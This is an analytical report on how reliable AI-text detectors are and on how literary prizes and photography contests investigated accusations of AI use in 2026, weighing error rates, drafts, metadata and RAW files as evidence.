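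Genre also affects false positive rates. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022 by well-known bloggers, scientists and fiction writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, about 10% of the fiction in the test. Poetry also seems more prone to false positives. Masrour and colleagues report that in the company's own tests, Pangram 3.3 had a false positive rate of 0.01% for long creative writing and 0.49% for poetry. At those rates, a poetry prize should expect about fifty times as many false flags per thousand entries as a short-story prize.

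Epoch AI found that three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, caught nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt. They did worse when the models were given five passages by a real author to imitate. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors rarely missed imitation fiction (Pangram missed one passage in 99), but each missed about a quarter or slightly more of the imitation scientific writing. Journals therefore have more reason than fiction prizes to doubt a detector's finding that a submission is human-written.

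Entrants can also use a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detection. When Jabarian and Imas put AI passages through one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reported that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten academic abstracts after humanizing. The tools and texts differed, so both findings may be right. But entrants can check their work with a detector and keep rewriting it until it passes, so a low score is poor evidence that they didn't use AI.

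Light editing causes a different problem. The same study had AI lightly edit abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that neither detector had flagged. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Those flags would be correct in a contest that bans all AI, but in a journal that lets authors polish their English with AI, they would cast suspicion on people who had followed the rules. The company claims that Pangram 4 labels only about 0.01% of AI-polished student writing as fully AI-generated, according to Kharisma. Even so, an organiser should be wary of treating a "mixed" label as proof. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero gave very few false "AI" labels to admissions essays from before ChatGPT, but that their false positive rates were much higher when "mixed" counted as AI.

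Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that of 500 newspaper articles Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero classed 108 as human. Nobody established which detector was right about those 108 articles.

Pangram claims a false positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, or about one document in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). When Kharisma reviewed the new version in August 2026, nobody outside the company had tested it, and the independent studies of earlier versions were all too small to confirm a rate that low. Desai and colleagues later tested Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human texts and it flagged none, which shows only that its false positive rate on such texts is below about 0.03%. Some apparent false positives have other causes. When veryfineprint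 tested old books in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, every "AI" verdict traced back to errors by the software that had converted the scanned pages into text, which in one case produced a table in Chinese from a blank page.

### Non-native and postcolonial English

In 2023, Stanford researchers ran several detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test. The detectors consistently misclassified the essays as AI-written. A likely reason is that learners use simpler, more common words, which makes their prose more predictable.

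Newer detectors do much better on the same essays. According to Emi and Spero, an updated GPTZero flagged 7.7% of them, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag, and Pangram flagged none. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. These are Pangram's own figures, but NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that most studies of Pangram have also found no false positives on non-native writing. The 2023 finding is no longer a good reason to reject a current detector.

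Results on TOEFL essays by language learners are weak evidence that detectors are fair to the writers in the 2026 disputes. Those essays differ from literary fiction from Trinidad or Zimbabwe, whose authors may have spoken English all their lives. Global Voices cites the critic Lina Abushouk, who argues that the conventions of "authentic" postcolonial prose are so well established that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. If she is right, human writers who work within those conventions might resemble AI more than other writers do. That worry is plausible, and tests on TOEFL essays can't rule it out.

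Bias can also come from how people choose which stories to test. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that the treatment of the accused writers "is racism". If people check ten times as many stories from one group, even a detector with the same false positive rate for everyone will produce ten times as many false accusations against that group. Screening every entry would remove this problem, but not any bias in the software.

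### Screening 7,806 entries

Organisers most need to know what share of flagged entries are AI-generated. As with human readers, this depends on how many entries are AI-generated as well as on the false positive rate. If a share *p* of entries is AI-generated, the detector catches a share *s* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, the share of flagged entries that are AI-generated is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

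If 5% of the 7,806 entries to the Commonwealth prize were AI-generated and a detector caught 95% of them, it would flag about 371 of the 390 AI entries. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 74 of the 7,416 human entries, so roughly one in six flagged entries would be the work of a human. The table shows how this share changes when the detector is more accurate or when fewer entries are AI-generated.

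| Entries that are AI-generated | False positive rate | AI entries flagged | Human entries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 371 | 74 | 83% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 371 | about 1 | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 74 | 77 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 74 | about 1 | 99% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, only about half the flags in the contest with fewer AI-generated entries would be right, even though the detector is equally accurate in both contests. At the 10% rate that Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai on fiction, only a third of flags would be right even if 5% of entries were AI-generated. The best detectors probably have a rate much closer to 0.01% for fiction of this length, but an organiser who picks a tool by searching the web may not find one of them.

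Screening every entry is also expensive. At Pangram 4's list price of $0.05 per 100 words, checking 7,806 stories as long as Nazir's, which Global Voices puts at 3,385 words, would cost about $13,000. Checking a shortlist of 25 would cost about $43 and risk far fewer false flags, but by then an AI-generated entry may already have taken someone's place on the list.

### The 25 earlier Caine winners

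*The Atlantic* defended its article about Kundizeza's story by telling NPR that one of the most accurate detectors had classed the story as almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners as 100% human. The magazine argued that it was therefore in the public interest to raise the possibility that the detector was right.

The clean record of the earlier winners gives this argument only limited support. If Pangram wrongly flags a share *f* of stories like these, the chance that it passes 25 human stories in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>25</sup>. With *f* at 50%, that chance is about one in 34 million, so the result refutes the idea that Pangram routinely flags prizewinning African fiction. With *f* at 5%, a clean run would still happen 28% of the time. Zero flags in 25 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the false positive rate for such stories is below about 11%, the rate at which the chance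 of a clean run falls to 5%.

The share of human-written stories that a detector wrongly flags ranges from almost nothing to 11%, and this greatly affects how far a flag can be trusted. If 5% of the stories in a pool are AI-generated, the detector catches 95% of those, and nothing else is known about a flagged story, the flag is right about 31% of the time at a false positive rate of 11%, and more than 99% of the time at a rate of 0.01%.

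Testing more stories of the same kind would narrow the range. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% would take 299 human stories with no flags, and showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000. Prizes for African writing could contribute entries from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, if the writers agreed. *The Atlantic* had already used the Commonwealth prize's archive for an informal test of bias, in a passage that Longreads (2026) quotes, but that archive has only dozens of winners. Fifty stories with no flags would lower the upper limit on the rate to about 6%.

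In tests on other fiction, Pangram flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's 1,000 novel excerpts, which on its own implies a false positive rate below about 0.3%, and none of Epoch AI's 165 fiction passages. A rate near 11% is therefore unlikely for fiction in general. Contemporary African short stories might still be flagged more often, since Jabarian and Imas's novels all predate 2000. Running the detector on the accused writer's own work from before 2022 would address that doubt more directly, by showing whether the writer's natural style gets flagged.

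Even a very low false positive rate wouldn't settle whether AI wrote a particular text. People now run many prizewinners, columns and posts through Pangram, and, as with readers' suspicions, only the flagged texts get reported. At a rate of one in 10,000, somebody who checks 10,000 human texts should expect one false positive. The Caine trustees examined drafts and file timestamps before they upheld the award. Unlike a detector's average error rate, those records are evidence about the particular story.

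### Objections to screening unpublished work

The early accuser in the New Statesman argues that prizes should at least run candidates through software such as Pangram and have human experts investigate any story it flags. The Commonwealth prize has avoided doing so partly because its entries are unpublished. This difficulty hardly arises for published books, since anyone with a copy can test them. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that all eight novels on the Prix Goncourt's second list were run through Pangram 4 in October 2026.

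An entrant to a short-story prize has given an unpublished manuscript to the organisers, not to a software company. Organisers can most simply address this by asking permission to share manuscripts in the entry rules, where writers already agree to let readers and judges see their work. This consent is weak, since writers can refuse only by not entering, but the same is true of every entry condition. It would not cover stories submitted under earlier rules.

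Writers may also worry that a company will keep their stories or use them for its own purposes. Organisers can negotiate terms, but Kharisma notes that Pangram offers zero data retention only to enterprise customers, at a price it doesn't publish. They can instead run a detector on their own computers, so that no manuscript is sent to a company. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed about five million web pages this way with Open Pangram, a smaller version of Pangram that anyone can use. Open Pangram is less accurate, and until they corrected for its errors, its flags substantially overstated how much AI text the web contained before chatbots were common.

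Chatbots can also undermine anonymous judging, because they can sometimes name a story's author. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the writers of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as very familiar, but did not name the writer of any of the 91 stories by unknown authors. Organisers who screen entries with a chatbot should therefore keep its full reply from the judges.

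The most serious objection is probably the lack of an appeal. If a contest silently dropped flagged entries, innocent writers would receive an ordinary rejection and not know there was anything to dispute. Those who did find out would struggle to challenge a score that comes without reasons. Kundizeza told NPR that people who dispute a detector's score come across as "anti-tech". The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns against accusing a writer on a detector's result alone, and Emi and Spero say much the same about their own product in academic cases. If organisers use a flag only to decide whom to ask for drafts, a false positive causes an honest writer some trouble and anxiety but does not keep them off the shortlist.

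A professor whom Kharisma quotes goes further and uses the detector only after gathering the other evidence. The professor treats it as a "last chance at exoneration" and drops the case if it classes the work as human. This protects the innocent well but lets off anyone whose AI text evades the software. The method wouldn't work for finding suspects among thousands of entries, but it suits cases where someone has already made an accusation.

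Routine screening may also change how honest people write. Global Voices describes a secondary-school student in Trinidad whose school limits the percentage of coursework that a checker may flag as AI. The checker flags her "perfect" papers, so she adds deliberate mistakes and loses marks for them.

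## Drafts, file histories and interviews in literary prizes

Prize organizers who doubt a detector's score can ask the writer for process evidence, such as drafts, file histories or an interview. But this evidence usually proves less than people hope, and some writers don't keep drafts or notes.

The Commonwealth and Caine prizes both examined evidence such as drafts, file histories or interviews in 2026 before upholding their awards. France's Prix Goncourt dropped a novel from its longlist after several detectors flagged it for AI use and accusers alleged plagiarism. Evidence from the author's files emerged only later, through his Canadian publisher.

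### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

*Granta* published the five regional winners on 12 May. The judges had called the language of Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" "sublime" and praised its "voice of restraint and quiet authority", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Readers soon picked out passages they thought were typical of ChatGPT.

The accusations then spread to two more winners. Scroll.in reports that Jenna Russell, a research scientist at Pangram, said three of the year's five winning stories seemed to be partly or wholly AI-written. Besides Nazir's, they were "The Bastion's Shadow" by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and "Mehendi Nights" by Sharon Aruparayil of India, supposedly 100% and 88% AI-written respectively. Pangram benefits from the publicity, though that doesn't make the scores wrong. The writers strongly rejected the accusations, according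 to *Granta*.

The foundation first responded on 19 May, when Farook wrote that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI, and that the foundation had confirmed this "upon further consultation". Three days later, Farook promised a full review. The foundation had therefore publicly vouched for its writers before investigating thoroughly, which made it harder for the review to reach a different conclusion without embarrassment.

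The review took a month. The foundation talked in detail with all five regional winners about how they had written their stories, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. Including the two winners whom Russell had not named was sensible, because their records could show what an unsuspected winner's drafts look like. On 22 June Farook announced that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

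The foundation ran no detector during the review, again because the entries were unpublished. That is a poor reason not to test the five winning stories, which *Granta* had already published by then. A better reason is that other people had already run the stories through Pangram and the scores were widely known, so testing them again would have told the foundation very little.

Farook's announcement lists the kinds of evidence but mentions no outside investigator and gives no details about any one story, such as the number of drafts or the hours of work. Readers therefore have to rely on the judgement of an organisation with an interest in the outcome. The finding may well be right, and there is a decent argument for keeping the details private, since few writers would want strangers examining their failed attempts. But the announcement gave people who already distrusted the prize little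 reason to change their minds.

Some critics relied on evidence about Nazir rather than the story. Kejera considers the rush to judgement "at least plausible" because Nazir had praised language models. During the review, Hosein, a former regional winner from Trinidad, told Global Voices that Nazir had admitted modifying his author photograph with AI, and asked why he would stop there. Both are weak evidence, because many people who like chatbots write their own fiction and a retouched portrait does not show who wrote a story. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* argues that the organisers should answer for having no rule on AI, but also raises the question of what would happen to Nazir's reputation if the supposed evidence proved circumstantial and false.

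The missing rule also limited the review. Entrants had confirmed only that the story was their own original work, so the foundation had to ask whether AI wrote the stories, rather than whether a writer had ever used it to check a fact or a spelling. Its finding covers only that narrower question, although the writers said they used no AI at all.

Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the foundation named Nazir the overall winner on 30 June, with a prize of £5,000. By then *Granta*, which had published the regional winners since 2012, had decided to end all its outside publishing partnerships. The magazine's board cited the controversy and its own "editorial integrity", but made no finding about any of the stories. Future winners will therefore lose a well-known place to publish, even though the foundation cleared the writers.

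The Commonwealth Foundation has not yet announced new rules. It postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to review its processes, entry rules and guidelines, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*. It has also begun discussing with other organisations whether literary prizes should use AI checkers.

### The Prix Goncourt

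The Académie Goncourt acted before it awarded its prize. Its longlist of sixteen novels included *C'était ça ou mourir* by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, which had already won a prize from the bookseller Fnac. In September accusers alleged that Orélien had used AI and plagiarised other writers. He denied that a machine had generated any sentence of the book, according to Yu.

On 25 September the Académie withdrew the novel, citing the accusations. Noovo Info's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection* (2026) quotes it as saying that it wanted to preserve its own integrity and that of the prize, and that its role is to honour literature written by women and men. The Académie did not announce a finding that AI had written the book.

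Its president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision a month later in an RTL interview, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). He cited strong suspicions of AI use and revelations of plagiarism, and said that everything pointed the same way whichever detector one used.

Agreement between detectors is some evidence, since good ones sometimes disagree, but it is easy to overrate. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human novels. Both will flag the same human novel once in 10,000 cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but once in 100 if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second detector adds nothing. Real detectors fall somewhere in between. They are trained on similar text, so a human style that misleads one may well mislead another. A novel's length also helps less than one might expect, because 300 pages in one person's style are not 300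 separate tests. The published error rates come mostly from English text, and Orélien writes in French.

Plagiarism is much easier to establish, because anyone can compare two passages. According to headlines in Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026), Orélien later acknowledged plagiarism and apologised. Most prizes would disqualify a book for that alone. The Académie may therefore have been right to withdraw the novel even if every detector was wrong, so the case is a poor test of how far a prize should trust detectors.

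Evidence about how Orélien wrote the book came from Boréal, the novel's publisher in Quebec. Boréal first suspended its promotion of the book. On 21 October, almost four weeks after the withdrawal, it dropped Orélien because an outside review had reportedly found signs of AI in the working documents' metadata (the information a file stores about itself). Boréal announced that AI had been used in the writing, but Yu notes that it still didn't know how much.

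That October, the eight novels on the Goncourt's second list were run through Pangram. On 3 November the prize went to Philippe Jaenada for *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, a long novel about an unsolved murder in 1940s Paris. The next day Jaenada told French radio that he had used AI three times. He had used ChatGPT for technical research and had made fun of its absurd answers to a technical question. He had also included one sentence written entirely by ChatGPT, to "play with the reader", and had told only the jury which one it was, Blick reports. Later that week, in RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026), he said AI had contributed half a sentence.

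Half a sentence is too small a share of a long novel for a scan of the whole text to be expected to reveal it. Jaenada kept promoting the book as the Goncourt winner. A headline in Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) refers to "questions of double standards".

Jaenada volunteered that he had used AI text, which by his own account amounted to only half a sentence, while Orélien faced allegations of plagiarism that he later acknowledged, at least in part. If the Académie wants to crown only literature written by women and men, it will need to decide how much AI text is too much and whether to take an author's word for the amount.

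### The Caine Prize

A few days after Kundizeza won the Caine Prize, *The Atlantic* published Vauhini Vara's article about "The Blue Fighter". Mutsaka reports that Pangram had flagged the whole story except for an excerpt from another author's poem. The software apparently picked out the one passage that Kundizeza had not written, but it could have done the same if it had mistaken Kundizeza's natural style for AI writing, since the poem is in someone else's style.

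The article also said that the narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot". According to Kejera, it cited the story's stereotypes about African life as further evidence of AI use. People also write stereotypes without AI, so this adds little to the case.

Kundizeza denied using AI and said that the story drew on his own family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. He responded to the suggestion that the story was unlike his earlier work by saying that writers "don't produce work from a single fixed template" and can improve a great deal in five years or more (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). That is true, so a change of style alone is weak evidence. A change that coincided with the arrival of chatbots would be somewhat more suspicious, but many young writers also improved in those years.

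The Caine Prize opened its review on 11 October, led by its interim director, Susi Owusu, and announced the result a month later. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the drafts' metadata. The prize reported that Kundizeza had created four draft Word documents before the final submission, representing "up to 27 hours of writing/editing". He had started with the idea in April 2025 and finished in June, after considerable communication with the poet who inspired the story. The reviewers found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the trustees let the award stand.

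NPR describes the 27 hours as the total time Kundizeza worked on the story, but the prize's wording makes it an upper limit. The figure is still believable. Caine entries must now be between 3,000 and 10,000 words, so 27 hours would mean writing and revising roughly 110 to 370 words an hour. The Santa Barbara student whose story the judges mistook for AI work had spent a similar amount of time on it.

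The most useful records were probably the ones other people held. The magazine supplied records of how the story developed, and the poet was the other party to the correspondence. To invent a story's history, an author would have to deceive these people at the time or persuade them to lie later. The Caine Prize accepts only published stories, which publishers enter, so there is nearly always an editor to ask. The Commonwealth prize takes unpublished stories directly from writers, many of them early in their careers, who may not have shown their drafts to anyone.

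The prize then tightened its rules for 2027. Publishers must sign a declaration about AI and plagiarism when they submit a story, and authors must sign one if they are shortlisted. The Caine Prize's *Enter the Prize* excludes AI-generated work and stories translated with AI. The translation rule matters because the prize accepts translations and gives the translator 30% of the winnings. The prize also promised guidance for judges on assessing and raising concerns, and a published process for reviewing them, which should let a writer accused next year find out what will happen.

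The Caine Prize has a separate AI Use Policy, which Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, summarises in *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). AI-generated text makes a story ineligible even if the author has edited or rewritten it, while grammar and spelling tools are allowed. The prize also needs the writer's consent before anyone runs the story through a detector.

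The consent rule can bind only the prize. Every entry is already in print, so a journalist can still scan the winner without asking, as *The Atlantic* did. A writer who refused consent might then first learn of a high score from a newspaper. Many writers might reasonably prefer a private check before the shortlist comes out, as long as the prize uses a flag only as a reason to ask for drafts.

The declarations also have limits. A publisher can describe its dealings with the author but usually can't know what the author did before sending the manuscript. The 2027 prize accepts stories published as early as 24 October 2023, so some authors will have to vouch for work they wrote three years before the policy existed, and they may not have kept their drafts.

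### Who gets accused

Ellah Wakatama, the chair of the Caine Prize, calls the treatment of the accused writers racism. The Radical Books Collective, an international group that organises book clubs and literary events, made a similar charge in October, writing that Black authors "are being targeted" and naming Nazir, Jerry Falade, Orélien and Kundizeza. *The Atlantic* told NPR that it did not "take lightly" the suggestion that a professional writer's work could be AI-generated. Its defence relied on the detector's result and the clean record of the 25 earlier winners. That evidence supports the detector's accuracy on stories of this kind, but it does not justify the choice of which prizes to scan, and uneven scanning leads to uneven accusations even if the software is fair.

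NPR also states that all the authors accused in the year's literary scandals were nonwhite. Its report discusses Nazir, Orélien and Kundizeza but not Aruparayil or DeMicoli, both of whom Pangram's researcher had named. The collective's list omits the same two writers. DeMicoli, the winner for Canada and Europe, comes from Malta. Scroll.in gives his country but not his race, and his nationality doesn't establish it. Because NPR's report omits him, it can't support a claim about everyone accused.

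A complete list wouldn't measure bias either. Caine Prize entrants must be nationals of an African country or have a parent who is African by birth or nationality, so any accusation against a Caine winner is against an African writer or the child of one. A fair test would compare how often people scan the winners of different prizes, and how often the scans wrongly flag writers from each group. No such comparison exists for the 2026 cases. Someone did scan every Commonwealth winner since 2012, which at least avoids singling out individuals. The three flagged writers came from Trinidad, Malta and India, but three are too few to show whether the software is fair.

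The same suspicion can also have different consequences for different writers. Jaenada had already published several well-known books and could joke about his half-sentence on the radio. Kundizeza told NPR that he had feared for his career and that some people still trust the Pangram score over the prize's review.

### What a file history can establish

A Word file typically stores its creation date, the name of the last person to save it, the number of saves and the number of minutes it has been open for editing. An online editor such as Google Docs also keeps a history of changes, so an investigator can see how the writer expanded, moved and deleted paragraphs. Separate drafts show less detail, because the investigator can compare each draft with the next but can't see what the writer typed and deleted in between.

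These records are good evidence of how long someone worked on a text and the order in which they made changes. They can make it very unlikely that an entrant copied a finished story from a chatbot shortly before the deadline, which is the simplest kind of cheating. They can also show that a version of the story existed on a certain date. A copy emailed to an editor or friend is especially good evidence of this, because an entrant can set back their own computer's clock but can't alter the copy in someone else's inbox.

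A file history can't establish who composed the words. Someone who retypes a chatbot's story will create a file with hours of apparently human work. They can pause and correct mistakes as they type, or ask the chatbot for a rough version and save that as the first draft. The count of editing minutes can be too high even without deception, since a document may stay open while its author is away.

A suspicious file history doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. A 3,000-word block that appears in a document all at once may have come from a chatbot, another program or the writer's phone. Some people write by hand and type up the result in an afternoon.

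The content of the changes between drafts is often more informative than the time they took. In a real revision, one decision tends to affect others. A writer cuts a character and then has to repair a later scene, or an editor queries a sentence and the writer answers the query in the next draft. Faking a consistent series of drafts takes effort, especially if it has to match other people's emails. But chatbots can also revise text, so this probably takes less effort than it used to.

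Metadata that points to AI deserves more weight than metadata that doesn't. If a file records that an AI program created or changed it, AI very likely played some part, though the record may not show whether the program wrote a chapter or only corrected punctuation. Boréal was in this position when it said that AI had been used but that it couldn't tell how much. The absence of such a record is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because plain text copied from a chatbot may carry no trace of its source. The drafts and correspondence were therefore stronger evidence in the Caine investigation than the lack of AI markers.

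Interviews test whether the writer knows the work well. An author should be able to explain why a scene comes where it does, what an earlier version contained and where a detail came from. Someone who submitted a chatbot's story without much thought would struggle, but someone who supplied the characters and plot from their own life and let AI write the prose could answer most of these questions honestly. Some good writers may also do badly because they are nervous, find it hard to talk about their work or rarely speak the language of the interview.

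Illustrators who challenge each other to draw live have a more direct test, because a painter can show a recognisable style in an hour. The test doesn't transfer well to fiction, since it would be unfair to ask a writer who spent three months on a story to produce another like it while strangers watch.

How far drafts should change anyone's mind depends on how strong the suspicion was beforehand and how hard the drafts would be to fake. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of honest writers could produce convincing drafts, and that 10% of people who submitted AI-generated stories could too. Honest writers would then be eight times as likely to produce them, so convincing drafts would divide the odds that AI wrote the story by eight. If the suspicion rests only on a detector's flag, the earlier calculations for detectors showed that the flag might be right 31% or 99% of the time, depending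 on a false positive rate that nobody has measured for such stories.

| Chance that AI wrote the story, from the flag alone | If 10% of AI users could fake the drafts | If 0.1% could |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 93% | 11% |

These figures are invented and don't apply to any real writer, but they help explain why two reasonable people could read the same review and disagree. Someone who thinks the detector is almost infallible will give little weight to drafts that one cheat in ten could fake, while someone with more doubts will consider the writer cleared. Independent forensic work and records held by third parties narrow the disagreement because they make a successful fake much less likely. A prize therefore has good reason to describe its evidence in some detail, as the Caine trustees did.

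Under the same assumptions, a prize that treated missing drafts as proof of AI use would disqualify the 20% of honest writers who have no convincing drafts.

### Standards of proof

None of the three prizes stated a standard of proof for removing a work. Their decisions, and an earlier one in Singapore, were based on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Prize | Evidence | Organisers' conclusion | Result |
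|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant Writers of Singapore, 2024 | Partly the detectors Scribbr and QuillBot | Three winning entries were AI-generated | Recalled all eight winners |
| Commonwealth, 2026 | Drafts, time-stamped documents, notes, interviews | "Satisfied" that AI did not write the stories | Upheld all five awards |
| Goncourt, 2026 | Several detectors, alleged plagiarism | Accusations put the prize's integrity at stake | Removed the novel |
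| Caine, 2026 | Drafts, metadata, interviews, publisher's records | "No evidence" that AI produced the story | Upheld the award |

Going by Yu's account, the Singapore organisers took the most severe action and had the least reliable evidence. Detectors do worse on poems than on stories, and the tools of 2024 were generally less accurate than the best ones now. The organisers may have had other good evidence, but they also recalled, at least for a time, the announced awards of five writers whose entries they did not call AI-generated.

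The Commonwealth finding is stronger than the Caine finding. The Commonwealth prize was satisfied that AI did not write the work in question, while the Caine trustees found no evidence of AI, which is only as reassuring as their search was thorough. Yet the Caine trustees published more to support their finding.

The Académie Goncourt in effect applied a lower standard, treating a serious and unresolved suspicion as enough. There is a case for this before a prize has been awarded. Let *p* be the probability that a work broke the rules, *a* the harm of removing an honest writer and *b* the harm of rewarding a dishonest one. Removing the work does less expected harm than keeping it when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, or when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two harms are equal, the organisers should remove the work once they think a breach more likely than not. If removing an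 honest writer is nine times as bad as rewarding a dishonest one, they should be more than 90% sure before removing it.

A lower standard of proof might be fair at the longlist stage, because an author who quietly fails to advance suffers much less than one who publicly loses an award. But Orélien's removal was public. When a famous prize announces that it is dropping a named author over accusations of AI use, most readers will take it as a verdict. The harm *a* is then nearly as great as if the Académie had made a formal finding, so the standard of proof should be nearly as high.

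Some smaller contests set out their standards in advance. Realm Makers' *Generative AI Policy for The Realm Awards and The Aurora Contest* allows officials to request drafts and other files at any stage. It describes detection software as unreliable and forbids disqualifying anyone on its results alone. Officials must consider "the totality of the evidence", including what the entrant says, and can revoke an award if they confirm a violation. The Commonwealth and Caine reviewers followed a similar process, but their contests' rules had not described it beforehand.

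The F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award in the Philippines puts more of the burden of proof on the writer. Its 2026 rules, quoted in *The burden of human authorship in the age of ChatGPT* (2026), let the organisers request drafts, revision histories, research notes or other evidence of authorship, and set a test of "satisfactory evidence of predominantly human" authorship. "Predominantly" sensibly allows for writers who use AI for small tasks. But an honest entrant with no records risks failing the test even if the organisers have no reason for suspicion.

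Prizes can reduce that unfairness by telling entrants before they start that they may have to show their drafts. The Santa Barbara contest required everyone to document the process, but it had only 41 entries. A prize with thousands of entries could ask everyone to keep their drafts but examine only those of the shortlist, about 25 writers in the Commonwealth's case. Even that would take a lot of work, since the foundation needed a month to review five.

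## Original files in photography and art contests

Photographers accused of using AI can often produce better evidence than writers can. A novelist's drafts show how long someone worked on a text, but not who composed the words. A camera's original file records the light that reached the camera, and a contest can compare that file with the submitted picture. This is a good way to expose altered or invented pictures, but some contests ask for the original file only if somebody is already suspicious.

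### What a RAW file contains

A digital camera's sensor is a grid of millions of light-sensitive points. On most cameras a red, green or blue filter covers each point, so the sensor measures only one colour there. A RAW file stores these measurements before software turns them into a picture. It typically has 4,096 or 16,384 levels of brightness for each point, while an ordinary JPEG has 256 per colour. It also stores details such as the camera model, the exposure and the time the photo was taken.

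Software makes a viewable picture by estimating the two missing colours at each point from neighbouring points, then adjusting contrast, colour and sharpness. RAW editors normally save a photographer's changes separately and leave the sensor data unchanged, so a photographer can process a picture heavily and still provide the original data.

Real sensor data also have statistical properties that are hard to fake. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel receives *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N*. In a bright area where each pixel receives 10,000 photons, the count varies by about 100, or 1%, while in a dark area where each receives 100, it varies by about 10, or 10%. Small differences in sensitivity between pixels leave the same faint pattern in every picture from a given sensor, and an analyst who has other pictures from the camera can look for it. An image generator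 makes a finished picture without sensor data, so a cheat would have to fabricate a matching RAW file.

### Comparing the original with the entry

World Press Photo, a contest for photojournalists and documentary photographers, has one of the best-documented checks. According to its *Verification process*, photographers who reached the later rounds in 2026 had to send the file as the camera recorded it, or drop out. One RAW frame per picture was enough, but photographers with only JPEGs had to send at least seven frames: the entry, three taken before it and three taken after. Phone users had to send a similar series straight from the phone. JPEGs are easy to edit and save again, but it is harder to fake seven frames in which the same people move through the same scene. AI video generators have probably made such a series easier to fake.

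Two analysts then compare the files independently. All About Photo's *What happened at the World Press Photo contest* describes technicians lining up the original and the entry on a screen and flipping between them by hand. Anything added, removed or moved shows up. The technicians also enlarge the pictures to look for smaller changes.

Comparing an entry with its RAW file can also clear a photographer. In 2013 critics suspected that the World Press Photo winner was a composite. An expert who compared it with the RAW file found that the photographer had lightened some areas and darkened others, and the experts cleared the photographer, according to Popular Photography's *Experts Confirm “Integrity” of 2013 World Press Photo Award Winner*.

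World Press Photo began requiring original files from everyone in the second-to-last round in 2014, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. In 2015 it disqualified up to 20% of the entries in that round, TIME reported. In 2016 it disqualified 29 of 174 finalists, seven for cloning (copying one part of a picture over another) and 22 for extreme processing, according to TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest*. Some of these photographers were careless rather than dishonest, and what counts as extreme processing is debatable. But jurors can't know from the finished picture alone that an object was removed, and a professional jury had let all these pictures through to the late rounds years before image generators were any good.

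Professional photographers seem to have little trouble supplying original files. In 2016, 99% of the photographers whom World Press Photo asked for files supplied them. Amateurs might do worse, since many shoot on phones and delete what they don't need. Few writing prizes could expect such a high share of writers to have kept convincing drafts.

Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the scene was real. Someone could display an AI-generated picture on a good screen, photograph it and submit the genuine RAW file. A photographer can also stage an event. World Press Photo therefore has outside researchers check the winners' captions, including whether the named people are in the picture, whether the place and date are right and whether the event happened. This ordinary journalistic checking would probably expose an invented scene even if the file looked perfect.

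### The bird photograph that passed

Bird Photographer of the Year requires shortlisted entrants to send a RAW file or an untouched JPEG. Before announcing its results in September 2025, the contest compared every awarded picture with its RAW file. A picture that appears to show swallows flying over a field of marigolds in India passed this check and won a Silver Award.

The contest later disqualified the winning picture after new information prompted a longer technical review, according to PetaPixel's *Bird Photographer of the Year Won’t Elaborate on Why It Disqualified Winner*. The contest announced that the picture "could not be verified as a genuine raw capture" and that the photographer had been unable to supply a valid RAW file when asked again. It refused to say more, citing possible legal implications.

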